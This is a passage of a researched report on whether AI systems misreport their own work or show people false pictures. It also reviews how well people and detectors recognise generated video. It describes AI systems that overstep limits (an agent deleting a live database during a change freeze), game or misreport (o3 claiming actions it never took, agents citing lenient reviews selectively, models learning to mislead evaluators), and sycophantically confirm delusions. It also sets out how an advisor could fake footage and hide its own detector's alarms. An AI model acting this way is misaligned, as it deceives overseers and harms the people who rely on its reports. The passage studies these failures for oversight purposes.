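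On the diamonds, all four methods beat simple training on either part of the data. It is unclear how close they came to a probe trained on the true outcomes, because the paper calls the gap small in some places and large in another. On the stories, a probe trained on the true outcomes was almost perfect. The conflict probe was the best of the other methods but did much worse, while simple training failed or even rated false passes above real successes. The conflict probe also helped with the text properties. On the programs, no method clearly improved on simple training.

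Part of the trouble was that the models did not predict the measurements well in the two harder collections. Their AUROC for predicting whether every measurement would look good was 93% for diamonds and 91% for stories, but 80% for programs and 75% for text properties. A model that can't predict a test result is unlikely to detect whether the program is really correct. The two harder collections also lack cases in which a failed attempt at tampering leaves strong evidence. Such evidence would also be missing if an AI system never failed when it tampered. The tests also didn't include a model that tried to evade the probes, as a system might learn to do if developers trained it against them.

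In 2025 Anthropic studied a related problem, which concerns what models state rather than what they predict about measurements. It compared methods for making models honest and for detecting lies, in settings where models make statements they believe to be false. Prompts that encourage honesty and training on general examples that discourage deception worked best. These tests used different data, so we can't tell from them whether anyone has improved on the 2023 scores.

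### Training on human approval

The benchmarks do not show whether ordinary training makes a model's false statements harder to catch. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained small language models on signals meant to stand for human approval, and had people judge the models' work before and after the training. In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer and could consult the passage. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to judge each program and could write and run their own tests.

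The reward for the questions came from a model of human judgements. One version of the model learned from people's verdicts on similar answers and arguments, and the other from general preferences between chatbot replies. The reward for the programs depended on passing the two easiest tests, because a pilot study had found that people mostly relied on a few simple tests.

| Task and reward | Evaluators' errors, before | Evaluators' errors, after | Wrong work accepted, before | Wrong work accepted, after |
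|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

People approved the trained models' work 6 to 14 percentage points more often, though it was hardly more correct. With the task-specific reward, they misjudged the work 58.5% of the time, which is worse than chance. The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they hadn't become careless.

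Both the original and the trained models made up evidence, but the original model's was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant. The trained model produced plausible statistics and more consistent arguments. In one case it supported its answer about open-access journals with invented figures, and an evaluator cited those figures as a reason to agree. Its wrong programs were harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic. One of them passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The original model's wrong program for the same problem passed 58.3%, but the original model's wrong programs often failed the evaluator's first test.

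Later scrutiny has weakened these results, which look like deceptive inflation in practice. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) reviewed the code and found that training had cut the passages so short that about 86–88% of the questions could not be answered from what remained. The reward model received the question, the answers and the argument but not the passage, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it. When they reran one version of the training, the model chose the same answer letter about 98% of the time and argued for it regardless.

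They then repeated that version with a newer model and the full passages. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the model no longer gained reward while getting answers wrong. When they cut the passages again but kept the newer model, accuracy fell back to little better than chance, yet the model still did not exploit the reward. The original effect therefore seems to have depended on more than the missing text. One of Wen's team replied that they had limited the information by design, because real evaluators have limited information too. Chandna and colleagues point out that the original paper doesn't mention this choice.

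The rerun did not repeat the human study, and it covered only the questions with the general reward. The criticism applies less strongly to the programming result, where training cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of the programs, which may have encouraged dense code. The figures in the table are accurate for the models that Wen's team trained, but they are a poor guide to how much ordinary RLHF misleads people when developers set it up properly.

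The experiment shows a habit learned in training. Nobody asked the models to deceive, and Wen and colleagues found that a model trained on actual correctness misled evaluators far less often when it was wrong. Intent is a poor description of the models' behavior because they had mostly never seen the text they needed, so they had no correct answer to withhold. The plant differs from both versions of the experiment because the advisor has the readings and the person rating its reports doesn't. In the original experiment, the model and the evaluator both mostly lacked the passage, and in the rerun both had it.

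Wen's team also tested a lie detector, a probe of internal activity, on their programming model, which training had made misleading. The probe reached an AUROC of 99.3% on a model with a deliberately planted backdoor, but did little better than guessing on the programming model. One possible reason is that the programming model didn't represent its own wrong programs as wrong, so the probe had no lie to detect.

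### Agents that describe their own work

Models now run programs, search the web and edit files, so many of their reports describe their own actions. In April 2025 the research lab Transluce published tests of a pre-release version of o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI. The model often described actions it had not taken. For example, it wrote that it had run code on a laptop outside the chat, although it had no tool for running code.

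The computation never took place, so the false account did not come from a faulty sensor. Transluce considered several explanations. Training may have rewarded right answers without checking how the model described its method. The model also lost access to its private reasoning from earlier turns, so when a user asked how it had obtained a number, it could give only a plausible account. In that case, it would have been filling a gap in its memory out of habit. The tests did not establish which explanation was correct.

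Users encountered similar behaviour after the release. Zvi Mowshowitz's *o3 Is a Lying Liar* collects complaints, including one from Peter Wildeford, who found that the model added made-up information to drafts of his emails. Such anecdotes can't show how often this happens, because people post about strange answers and not ordinary ones.

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was trying out Replit's commercial AI coding agent. By his account in SFist (2025), the agent deleted his live production database although he had ordered a freeze on all changes. He also accused it of inventing reports and user data and of claiming that recovery was impossible.

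The agent's claim about recovery was false. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent ruled out a rollback, which returns a database to an earlier state, and that Lemkin then recovered the data himself. Trying the recovery let him check the claim without trusting the agent. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion on 20 July and called it unacceptable. In California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It*, Masad says that the company had backups and would refund Lemkin. Replit also separated its development databases from the live ones, improved its rollback system and began work on a mode in which the agent can plan but not change the code.

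Accounts differ on whether the agent invented the data before or after the deletion. Data invented beforehand can't have been meant to hide the deletion, though it might have hidden earlier faults. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) reports that Lemkin was blogging about the tool by 12 July, six days before his post about the deletion. OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an incident record with an AI-generated summary, presents the invented data as a cover-up. It also lists permanent data loss, which doesn't fit with the recovery Fortune describes.

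When Lemkin pressed the agent, it wrote that it had "panicked" and, as Tom's Hardware quotes it, had made "a catastrophic error in judgment". Screenshots of this explanation spread widely, but it is weak evidence of motive. A language model accused of a fault can produce a fitting apology whatever the cause, much as a human simulator produces whatever answer a person would expect. According to Fortune, Lemkin allowed that the agent might not have known about the recovery options. Plain error would explain the false claim about the rollback. The invented data are harder to explain as a mistake, but the public record doesn't show what the agent had worked out when it created them.

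The Replit case is the closest one here to an advisor that edits the plant's archive, because the agent that caused the damage could also write to the records a person would use to assess it. Neither that case nor the o3 reports involved a camera or sensor. They are evidence that AI systems misdescribe their own work, but it is an inference that such systems might also alter a live picture.

Agents that do research are easier to check because someone else can judge the finished work. R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* shows how such agents can overstate their results by citing favorable reviews selectively. The agents, which used Claude Opus 4.8 as the main model, spent up to six days on questions from unpublished papers and had to review their own drafts with several automated tools. They gave too much weight to the most lenient tool, which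 had recommended accepting early drafts, and cited it in their final reports. On one paper, their own review had not returned an acceptance in any of ten rounds. The human researchers who wrote the original papers rejected both of the agents' papers.

Here, at least, the agents had the unfavourable verdicts, so lack of information can't explain why they chose the lenient tool. But the choice doesn't prove that they intended to mislead, because an agent that sincerely overrated its paper would also have preferred that tool. The agents misjudged much else about their projects, including when to abandon a failing approach, and the reviewers complained that the prose hedged too much.

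Developers acknowledge related behaviour in their system cards, the documents that describe a model's abilities and risks at release. OpenAI concedes in its card for GPT-5.6 Sol that the model sometimes cheats, according to *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026). Cheating on a task is different from lying about it, but the two are hard to separate in practice, because if an agent games a test and reports the score without comment, the user will assume the score is honest.

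### Conversations that confirm a false picture

In all of these cases the system supplied the falsehood, but in ordinary conversation the user often does. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, examined 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. They studied several ways an assistant might weaken a person's control over their own life, including by distorting the person's view of reality. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic.

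The researchers mostly measured "reality distortion potential", meaning whether a conversation could lead the user to form false beliefs, even if it did not. In a mild case, Claude might leave a mistaken statistic uncorrected. In a moderate case, Claude endorsed a questionable belief or gave biased information. In a severe case, Claude confirmed a delusion, such as a government plot against the user, or the conversation contained fabricated information. One Claude model screened out conversations of little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger one rated the rest. No human reviewers read the conversations. The researchers worked from the ratings and from summaries of groups of similar conversations, which protected users' privacy but made details harder to check.

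Severe potential appeared in 0.076% of conversations, which Anthropic's summary gives as about 1 in 1,300. In 0.048% of conversations, users showed signs of having adopted a false belief, such as acting on it. Sharma and colleagues consider this figure a likely minimum, since people can act on a false belief without telling the assistant. For a service with 100 million daily conversations, a rate of 0.076% would mean about 76,000 conversations with severe potential each day.

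Both rates depend on the quality of the ratings. More than 95% of the model's ratings on the test set were within one level of a human's, but that is a lenient standard on a four-level scale. A rater who always answered "mild" would meet it for every verdict except "severe". The screening step also removed a little over 10% of the conversations it should have kept. A rater that sees only the conversation can recognise a far-fetched conspiracy more easily than a fluent false statement about a stranger's workplace, so less obvious factual errors are probably undercounted.

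In the conversations rated moderate or severe, Claude most often agreed with what the user already believed, and it seldom invented things. The next most common problem was false precision, where it gave exact answers to questions nobody could answer, most often about what another person thought or felt. In one group of conversations, users described technical glitches and coincidences at work as signs of surveillance, and Claude emphatically confirmed each one. The users then added to the story and returned for more confirmation. Most conversations of this type got worse as they went on.

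Some people acted on what they had come to believe by cancelling subscriptions, sending accusing messages, ending relationships or preparing public announcements. Most of them said they still believed it and expressed no regret. A manager who already suspected her night shift of sabotage could similarly act on that belief if an AI advisor agreed with her, even if every reading from the plant was accurate.

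User ratings of such conversations may help explain where the habit comes from. The researchers also analysed more than 500,000 interactions that users had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort reality got a larger share of thumbs-up than average, as did those in which the user seemed to have adopted a false belief. But ratings were well below average where users had acted on Claude's advice against their own values, for instance by sending a message it had drafted and regretting it at once. Unlike users who regret a message, those who have adopted a false belief don't know that anything went wrong and think they have been helped.

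People who press these buttons aren't typical users, and each rating covers a whole conversation. Nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more sceptical reply. The share of conversations with moderate or severe potential of any kind also rose over the year, but the researchers couldn't separate changes in the models from changes in who gave feedback and how much they disclosed.

Agreement that pleases the user looks like a trained habit, and none of this is evidence of intent. Earlier research had found that human feedback can encourage such agreement. Even Chandna and colleagues, who doubt the 2024 experiment, accept that training on user feedback has led production systems to mislead users. The Claude data show that the incentive exists, but not that it produced these conversations.

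Sharma's team therefore also tested a preference model, also called a reward model. They wrote 360 artificial prompts that invited bad answers, for example by asking the assistant to confirm a dubious claim, and sampled 32 replies to each. Although the preference model was meant to reward helpful, honest and harmless replies, it sometimes scored the more distorting reply higher and did not reliably discourage such replies overall.

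## Tests of whether people and software can tell generated video from real video

The systems in these studies misreported events in words. An AI advisor that controls a plant's screens could also show the manager generated video of a dry floor under a leaking tank. Researchers have measured how often people and detection software recognize generated video.

### Matched clips of people speaking

Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026), in *DF26*, had seven video generators imitate 271 real clips of a person speaking, which produced 2,420 fakes. Of the real clips, 100 show a person talking straight to the camera, 100 are studio interviews and 71 are official statements. Every clip is silent, lasts five seconds and has the same resolution and compression format. The researchers rejected clips with captions, logos or a second face, so that nobody could use these details to tell real from fake.

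Google's Gemini 2.5 described each real clip from four frames, covering the person, clothes, lighting, background and camera position, and every generator worked from that description. Four generators were commercial: Kling 3.0, Grok Imagine 1.0, Google's Veo 3.1 and Alibaba's Wan 2.6. Three were open models that anyone can run: Alibaba's Wan 2.2, Tencent's HunyuanVideo 1.5 and Lightricks' LTX 2.3. The open models also made a second version of each clip that started from the real clip's first frame, so only the later frames were generated. The commercial models made no videos of official statements, because the platform that sold access to them restricted such videos.

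The viewers were volunteers, mostly students at technical universities. In each session they labelled 30 clips as real or fake and could replay each one up to ten times. Half the clips were fake, but nobody told the viewers this. Ten of the 30 clips came from DF26 and ten from each of two other datasets, CelebDF++ and DeepSpeak v2, whose fakes are mostly swapped or animated faces. About 118 people completed 232 sessions.

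They recognised 52.6% of the DF26 fakes, compared with 74.5% in CelebDF++ and 69.8% in DeepSpeak v2. Their scores on real clips were much the same in all three, at 76.0%, 75.5% and 72.8%. (The paper's own counts for each generator add up to 588 correct answers out of 1,151 on the DF26 fakes, or 51.1%, but the difference is too small to matter.)

Viewers in the study by Shykula and colleagues did better than the paper's description, barely above chance, suggests. They called 52.6% of the fake clips fake, but only 24% of the real ones. Had they seen no difference, the two rates would have been the same. With equal numbers of real and fake clips, they were right 64% of the time. The paper's supplement does compare against the rate for real clips when it assesses the clips that LTX 2.3 made from a real first frame. People recognised 25.2% of those as fake, so for practical purposes they could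 not tell them from real footage.

An ability of this size would not help the manager much. Suppose she thinks there is a 10% chance that a clip is generated, and she can tell generated clips from real ones as well as the students can. By Bayes' rule, the chance rises to about 20% if the clip looks fake to her and falls to about 6% if it looks real.

Mixing the datasets may have lowered the DF26 score somewhat, because after people see a badly swapped face, a fully generated speaker may look real by comparison.

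### Other measurements of human accuracy

Several other groups tested people on video from recent generators, each using different kinds of scenes. Liang, Ma and colleagues (*Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?*, 2026) gave nine generators the first frame of real footage of wars, disasters, accidents and similar events, and 20 reviewers judged the results. Xue, Qian and colleagues (*Sure Enough to Share?*, 2026) showed 973 American adults everyday scenes made with Sora 2, Veo 3 and Midjourney. Sarfraz, Mubashar Karim and Kim (*Synthetic Realities*, 2025) used historical footage, film scenes and nature. Shi, Jiang and colleagues (*How do people watch AI-generated videos of physical scenes?*, 2026) tracked viewers' eyes as they watched events such as a match going into a glass of water. Runway's *The Turing Reel* reports a test of the company's own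 generator, Gen-4.5. Runway sells Gen-4.5, so it gains if people find the output convincing, but it published its method and generated each clip only once, without picking the best attempt.

| Study | People | Right on generated clips | Right on real clips | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shykula and colleagues | about 118 | 53% | 76% | 64% |
| Liang and colleagues | 20 | 60% | 72% | 66% |
| Xue and colleagues | 973 | 62% | 63% | 62% |
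| Sarfraz and colleagues | 87 | 57% | 64% | 60% |
| Shi and colleagues | 40 | 64% | 69% | 66% |
| Runway | 1,043 | 56% | 58% | 57% |

The averages fall between 57% and 66%, so DF26 is not an outlier. People score about the same on still images. *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?*, an analysis for Microsoft by Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues, covers an online quiz in which more than 12,500 people made about 287,000 judgements and got 62% right. Shykula and colleagues also cite a 2024 meta-analysis by Alexander Diel and others, which covered 56 papers and put human accuracy near chance. It was published before any of the seven generators in DF26 came out.

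Runway's headline claim is that over 90% of participants could not reliably tell generated video from real video. To pass, a participant had to get at least 15 of 20 clips right, and 99 of the 1,043 did. That threshold is hard to reach, since a person who is right 65% of the time would reach it only about once in four attempts. If every participant had the same 57.1% chance of being right on each clip, about 83 of them would have passed by luck, so the 99 who passed are weak evidence that a minority is unusually good at this.

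Accuracy also depends on what the video shows. Runway's participants did best on faces, hands and human actions (58–65%) and fell below chance on animals and architecture (45–47%). In the Microsoft quiz, too, people were best at portraits and struggled with natural and urban landscapes. Footage of a tank, some pipes and a concrete floor would probably be among the harder subjects to judge.

Differences between generators are even larger. Reviewers in Liang's study recognised 76% of the clips from OmniWeaving as fake, but only 41% of those from Seedance 2.0. Results differ on whether fakes from commercial generators are harder to recognise than those from open ones. Liang's reviewers recognised 53% of the commercial fakes and 69% of the open ones, whereas people in DF26 recognised 65% of the commercial fakes and 41% of the open ones.

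It is also unclear whether starting from a real picture makes generated video harder to recognise. It did in DF26, but Sarfraz and colleagues found the reverse. In their study, people recognised 79% of clips animated from an image as generated, compared with 43% of clips made from text alone. However, the study seems to have used a different model for each method, so the result may have more to do with the models.

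The manager could ask the night shift to look at a doubtful clip as well. This helps less than it would if reviewers made independent mistakes, because people tend to fall for the same clips. In Liang's study, individual reviewers mistook a generated clip for a real one 34% of the time. With independent mistakes, about 72 of the 16,038 clips would have fooled five reviewers in a row, but 633 did. Part of the excess comes from a few very good generators.

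People also doubt real footage. Liang's reviewers judged real crisis videos to be generated 23% of the time. In *Is Seeing Believing?* (2026), some viewers in every group thought the video was digitally altered, including the group that watched the untouched original.

Confidence seems a poor guide to who is right. Xue and colleagues divided their participants into four groups by score. The lowest group got 45% of the clips right and felt 62% sure of its answers on average, while the top group got 82% right and felt 67% sure. Some of this pattern is due to chance. On a test of only 18 clips, luck alone would give the scores of equally able people a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points. The actual figure was 14, so many people in the bottom group were probably just unlucky, though they still had little sense of how badly they had done.

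All of these figures come from people who knew that some clips were fake. Shi and colleagues had the same participants first describe one set of clips and then look for fakes in another. In one generated clip, a balloon bursts while a rod in the apparatus next to it becomes two rods. People who only had to describe the clip mostly watched the balloon, while people looking for fakes looked more at the apparatus. Where people looked varied with whether they believed a clip was real, but hardly at all with whether it was real. A manager checking her screens for leaks, like the people describing clips, isn't looking for fakes, so she would probably do worse at spotting them than the table suggests.

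### Two studies in which people did well

*Deepfake Synthesis vs. Detection* (Hasan, Saha and colleagues, 2026) found that people were much better than software at telling generated video from real video. People had an AUROC of 93.1%, while ten detectors ranged from 50% to 72%. The clips were silent and five seconds long, as in DF26, so neither sound nor length can explain why the two studies' results differ.

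Part of the explanation is arithmetic. The study's 271 participants each rated 20 clips from a pool of 320 on a five-point scale, and Hasan and colleagues averaged the ratings for each clip. That makes roughly 17 ratings per clip, and the 93.1% is the score of the group. If single viewers were right 65% of the time and made independent mistakes, a majority of 17 would be right 90% of the time. (Their mistakes are not independent, so this overstates the gain.)

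The remaining difference between the two studies comes mostly from the generators used. Those in Hasan's study date from about 2021 to 2024 and animate or swap a face. Two of them, HyperReenact and TPSMM, were also used to make fakes for CelebDF++, so the students in the DF26 study saw clips from both. The students recognised 33 of 34 HyperReenact clips (97%) and 74% of the TPSMM clips as fake. Hasan's raters, with their ratings averaged, caught 95% and 68%, so the two studies roughly agree when the generators are the same. Hasan's raters caught only 47.5% of the group of clips from the most advanced generators.

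The software detectors were also old, published between 2018 and 2023. One of them, MesoNet, labelled every clip fake. People's AUROC was more than eight points higher on high-resolution clips than on low-resolution ones. Nearly three-quarters of the participants had used tools such as ChatGPT or Midjourney, and those who had tended to make fewer mistakes.

Klein, Choudhury and colleagues (2026), in *Real or Synthetic?*, found that 36 observers reliably identified synthetic clips, some of them with sound. The observers saw or heard two clips in turn and chose the synthetic one, which is easier than judging a clip alone. Outside such a test, a viewer usually has no genuine recording of the same event for comparison. Signal detection theory, the standard mathematics for such judgements, predicts that viewers with the sensitivity Xue and colleagues measured, who are right about 63% of the time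 on single clips, should be right about 68% of the time on pairs. That gain is too small to explain the observers' reliability, so their clips probably also had more visible faults than those Xue and colleagues used. Observers did best when they could see the video and worst with sound alone, and they noticed unnatural body movement more than odd textures.

Looking longer helps people spot a fake only if it has a visible flaw. In *Detect AI-generated faces in a glance?*, longer viewing of still pictures improved people's accuracy on swapped faces but not on faces that the generator StyleGAN had created from scratch.

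### How detectors work

Most detectors are classifiers. Their developers collect real and fake clips and train a neural network until it gives the fakes higher scores. The form in which the network receives the video determines what information it can use.

Frame-based detectors score individual frames based on traces that generators can leave, such as regular patterns in the pixels, the wrong kind of noise or unnatural textures, some too faint to see. In the DF26 tests, such a detector scored 32 evenly spaced frames and averaged the scores to rate the clip. This method ignores the order of the frames, so it misses an object that looks fine in every frame but changes size between them.

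Temporal detectors compare frames. PwTF-DVD, one of those in the DF26 tests, analyses how quickly each pixel changes over time, which can expose flicker or overly smooth movement.

Many newer detectors start from a large vision model that other developers have trained on huge collections of ordinary pictures. The model turns a frame into a list of numbers, or features, that describe its content and appearance, and the detector learns which features are associated with fakes. Detector developers hope that these broad features depend less on any one generator than patterns learned from scratch. GenD-PE, the best detector on DF26, works this way.

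*Training-free Detection of Generated Videos via Spatial-Temporal Likelihoods* (Ben Hayun, Betser and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that uses no generated videos in training. It estimates how likely a clip's appearance and motion would be in a real video and treats unlikely clips as suspect. This method cannot overfit to one generator's videos, but it would still miss generated videos that imitate ordinary footage well enough.

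### Why scores fall on new generators

Shykula and colleagues tested nine detectors, all trained on FaceForensics++, a 2019 dataset of manipulated faces. The detectors' AUROC, a measure on which guessing scores 50% and perfect detection scores 100%, ranged from 76% to 94% on CelebDF++ and from 44% to 70% on DF26. The detector that did best on CelebDF++, at 94.3%, scored 49.8% on DF26, about the same as guessing. GenD-PE scored 69.7% on DF26 with all clips pooled, or 72.7% as an average over the generators.

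Software can learn to detect a swapped face by finding the join between the face and the real picture around it. A detector that relies on that join will miss a fully generated clip, which has none, however odd the rest of the picture is. Detectors can also fail when the type of generator changes. Older generators often used generative adversarial networks, which learn by trying to fool a second network and leave traces peculiar to each model. Newer ones are mostly diffusion models, which learn to turn noise into a picture step by step, and their output is statistically closer to real footage. Hasan and colleagues explain that detectors trained on the older fakes rely on those traces and do badly when they are missing.

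The results are uneven across generators. Clips marked "from frame" started from a real first frame, and all the others came from text alone. For comparison with the second column, people called 24% of real clips fake.

| Generator | Fakes that people recognised | AUROC of GenD-PE | AUROC of Effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok Imagine 1.0 | 76.5% | 66.5% | 13.6% |
| Wan 2.6 | 75.2% | 88.3% | 29.0% |
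| Kling 3.0 | 58.5% | 71.0% | 32.3% |
| Wan 2.2 | 52.1% | 58.6% | 30.4% |
| Veo 3.1 | 47.5% | 76.6% | 21.3% |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5, from frame | 46.0% | 64.8% | 44.3% |
| LTX 2.3 | 45.4% | 71.4% | 45.5% |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | 42.7% | 82.7% | 68.8% |
| Wan 2.2, from frame | 33.6% | 66.1% | 61.7% |
| LTX 2.3, from frame | 25.2% | 81.5% | 61.6% |

The detector Effort has an AUROC of 13.6% on Grok's clips, which is worse than guessing. In 86% of pairs, it rates the real clip as more likely to be generated than Grok's. Reversing its verdicts would make it good at detecting Grok's clips but bad at detecting HunyuanVideo's, so a user would have to know which generator made a clip to know whether to reverse them.

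People and software also fail on different clips. When LTX 2.3 generated clips from a real first frame, viewers could not tell them from real video, but they were among the easier clips for GenD-PE to detect. Grok's clips were among the harder ones for GenD-PE, though viewers could tell them from real video. Using both people and software should therefore catch more generated clips than using either alone, but someone has to decide what to do when they disagree.

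The nine detectors were trained on seven-year-old material, so Shykula and colleagues retrained one of them, GenD-PE, on new fakes. They trained it only on clips of official statements, with fakes from a single open generator, and tested it on the other two kinds of clip. Training on clips that HunyuanVideo generated from a first frame raised its AUROC from 66.5% to 96.8% on Grok and from 76.6% to 95.6% on Veo 3.1, although the training data included neither generator. So these fakes do contain usable traces, and the older detectors performed well below the mathematical limit for any detector. But the retrained detector's AUROC fell from 86.5% to 67.0% on clips that LTX 2.3 generated from a first frame. Nobody could have predicted which training generator would work, and training on Wan 2.2 instead hardly changed the average over all generators, while training on LTX 2.3 lowered it.

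Liang and colleagues tested seven detectors on their crisis footage, including some designed for fully generated video, and got much the same result. The average AUROC was between 44% and 57%, depending on the generator. With the threshold set to flag 5% of real clips as fake, the detectors caught on average between 3% and 8% of the fakes, compared with 5% for flagging clips at random.

Liang and colleagues also investigated what one successful detector, Skyra, had learned. Skyra is a language model that can process images and that its developers trained further to detect generated video. It receives 16 frames from a clip, each labelled with its time. One version flagged 34% of Wan 2.2's clips as generated when their lengths varied and 96% when nearly all of them lasted five seconds. When the researchers replaced the times with frame numbers but kept the same images, Skyra's average accuracy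 over all generators fell from 68.5% to 54.4%. One class, real or generated, was overrepresented among the training clips that ended at exactly five seconds, so Skyra had probably learned to use the times to classify clips.

Ordinary handling of a video file makes detection software miss even more fakes. Liang and colleagues recompressed the clips, halved their width and height, reduced them to eight frames a second and added a small news badge. Skyra and a similar model, tested in five configurations, flagged an average of 46% of the fakes before these changes and 1.4% after them. Recompression alone lowered the figure to 30%, and adding the badge to the recompressed clips lowered it to 14%, although a badge has no bearing on whether the scene is real. A plant's video system may also shrink its footage, drop frames and print a label in the corner.

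### Asking a chatbot

Many people would ask a chatbot whether a clip is real instead of running a detector. Chomnalez and Marchl (2026), in *AI Fools Itself*, tested this for NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims online. They made 20 videos of false news with OpenAI's generator Sora, removed the visible watermark with a free tool and uploaded the videos to three chatbots. They asked each chatbot "is this real" and "is this AI-generated" about every video, for a total of 40 questions per chatbot.

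xAI's Grok failed to identify the video as generated in 38 of the 40 answers, OpenAI's ChatGPT in 37 and Google's Gemini in 31. With the watermark left in, Gemini made no mistakes, ChatGPT failed in 7.5% of answers and Grok in 30%. Grok attributed one watermarked clip to "Sora News", which does not exist.

Refusals to answer counted as failures because the user learned nothing from them. The test contained no real videos, so a chatbot that called everything fake would have had a perfect score. Chomnalez and Marchl do not give the models' version numbers, and all three companies have released newer models since January 2026.

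Tests with real clips suggest that chatbots are strongly biased towards answering "real". In *VideoASMR-Bench* (2025), GPT-5 labelled 98 of 100 real videos correctly but did worse on generated ones. Liang and colleagues found that a later model, GPT-5.5, labelled over 99% of their real clips correctly but recognised only 3–4% of the generated ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro was more balanced and got 63% right overall, about as good as a person. When Liang and colleagues asked GPT-5.5 for a numerical rating as well as a verdict, its verdicts still called almost every clip real, but its ratings reached an AUROC of 62%, so they reflected some signs of generation that the verdicts did not.

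The British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked several chatbots about claims it was investigating and recorded 39 major errors in five months. In most of the errors about AI-made material, the chatbots accepted it as real, but Gemini 3.1 Pro also called real footage of a 2020 market fire AI-generated, and repeated the error after Full Fact published its correction. The count does not give an error rate. Google objected that Full Fact had used out-of-date models through a developer channel, and OpenAI objected that the questions contained links to posts instead of the video files.

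A wrong answer from a chatbot can do more harm than no answer, because it may come with invented support. One of NewsGuard's videos showed a fictitious arrest of a six-year-old by US immigration officers. ChatGPT and Gemini both told the testers that news sources confirmed the incident or were consistent with it. A user might then believe that independent reports back up the fake video. The chatbots seldom mentioned that they could not detect generated content. ChatGPT did so in 2.5% of the tests, Gemini in 10% and Grok in 13%. An OpenAI spokesman confirmed to NewsGuard that ChatGPT cannot detect it.

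### Asking the system that supplied the picture

ChatGPT's results with Sora show that a company's chatbot can fail to recognise video from the same company's generator. The chatbot has no record of what the generator made, so it has to classify the video by its appearance, as it would any other.

The manager's question to her advisor may be different, since the advisor could have a record of generating the clip. It would then not have to judge by appearance, but it might not answer honestly. Whatever led it to show her a false picture, such as an intruder's instructions or training that rewarded quiet days, would probably also lead it to say the picture is real. A human simulator would tell her the clip is real because she would conclude that from watching it.

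If the advisor has no record of the clip, perhaps because another program made it, its answer is only as reliable as its ability to detect generated video. Suppose it performs as well as GPT-5.5 did on the crisis footage, and the manager thinks there is a 10% chance that the clip is generated. If the advisor tells her the clip is real, she should lower that to about 9.8%. If it tells her the clip is generated, the chance rises to at least 29%, which is high enough to take seriously. But an advisor trying to deceive her could discard any clip that its own check flagged as generated, so she would never get an alarm about a fake.

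A second chatbot from another company is a better check, but not a fully independent one. NewsGuard tested three chatbots on a generated clip of an airline employee throwing a passenger off a plane because of a "Make America Great Again" hat, and all three identified it as real.

Gemini did much better with images from Google's own generator, Nano Banana Pro. It recognised all five that NewsGuard tried, even without their visible watermarks. Google puts an invisible mark called SynthID into these images, and the Gemini app can check for it, so the answer need not depend on how convincing the picture looks. The plant's owners could require such a mark in everything the advisor generates. They would have to check for it with software that the advisor doesn't run, and this still wouldn't protect them against a clip from a generator that adds no mark.

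## Experiments on how altered images and displays change belief and memory

A false clip that gets past the manager and her software could mislead her about the tank. It could also change her memory of things she saw or did herself. Psychologists began testing this with ordinary editing software years before AI could generate convincing video.

### Doctored video of a person's own actions

Nash and Wade (2008), in *Innocent But Proven Guilty*, accused students of something they had not done. Thirty students at the University of Warwick answered 15 trivia questions on a computer and bet fake money on their answers. They took money from a pile called the bank when a green tick marked an answer right, and returned money when a red cross marked it wrong. A camera filmed them throughout.

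The students returned two or three hours later. In the meantime, the researchers had picked a clip of each student in one group correctly taking money and replaced the tick on the screen with a cross. The experimenter told every student that a video showed them taking money after a wrong answer. Half of them also watched the doctored clip. The experimenter then asked the students to sign a confession, which would cost them their £6 payment. If they refused, they would have to see the professor in charge.

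People may sign a confession just to end an awkward meeting, so the researchers also measured belief. An assistant posing as another participant chatted with each student in the waiting room and secretly recorded the conversation. Two raters, who didn't know which students had seen a clip, judged from the transcripts whether each student believed the accusation.

In a second experiment, the researchers accused 30 other students of doing it three times. A separate panel had rated doing it three times as much harder to believe of oneself than doing it once. Each group in the table had 15 students.

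| | Accused once, told of a video | Accused once, shown the video | Accused three times, told of a video | Accused three times, shown the video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed the confession | 15 | 15 | 14 | 14 |
| Said they had done it | 9 | 10 | 2 | 11 |
| Said they might have done it | 1 | 5 | 7 | 2 |
| Guessed at or invented details of how | 1 | 2 | 0 | 5 |

Nearly everyone signed, whether or not they saw a clip. When students were accused of one mistake, watching the clip hardly changed how many were sure they had made it. They had got ten of the 15 questions wrong on average, so one mistake with the money was easy to believe. When students were accused of three mistakes, 11 who saw the clip were sure they had made them, compared with two who only heard about it.

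The students had good reason to trust the recording, because a moment's carelessness leaves little trace in memory, and a recording is usually better evidence than the lack of a memory. One student had a false belief about the past but no false memory. When the assistant asked whether they remembered the act, the student replied, "No, but I've looked at the video, and it's kind of quite clear".

The groups were small, and no group was accused without mention of a video. Nash and Wade therefore can't say how much of the belief came from the video and how much from an experimenter who seemed sure of the facts.

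### Witnesses to something that never happened

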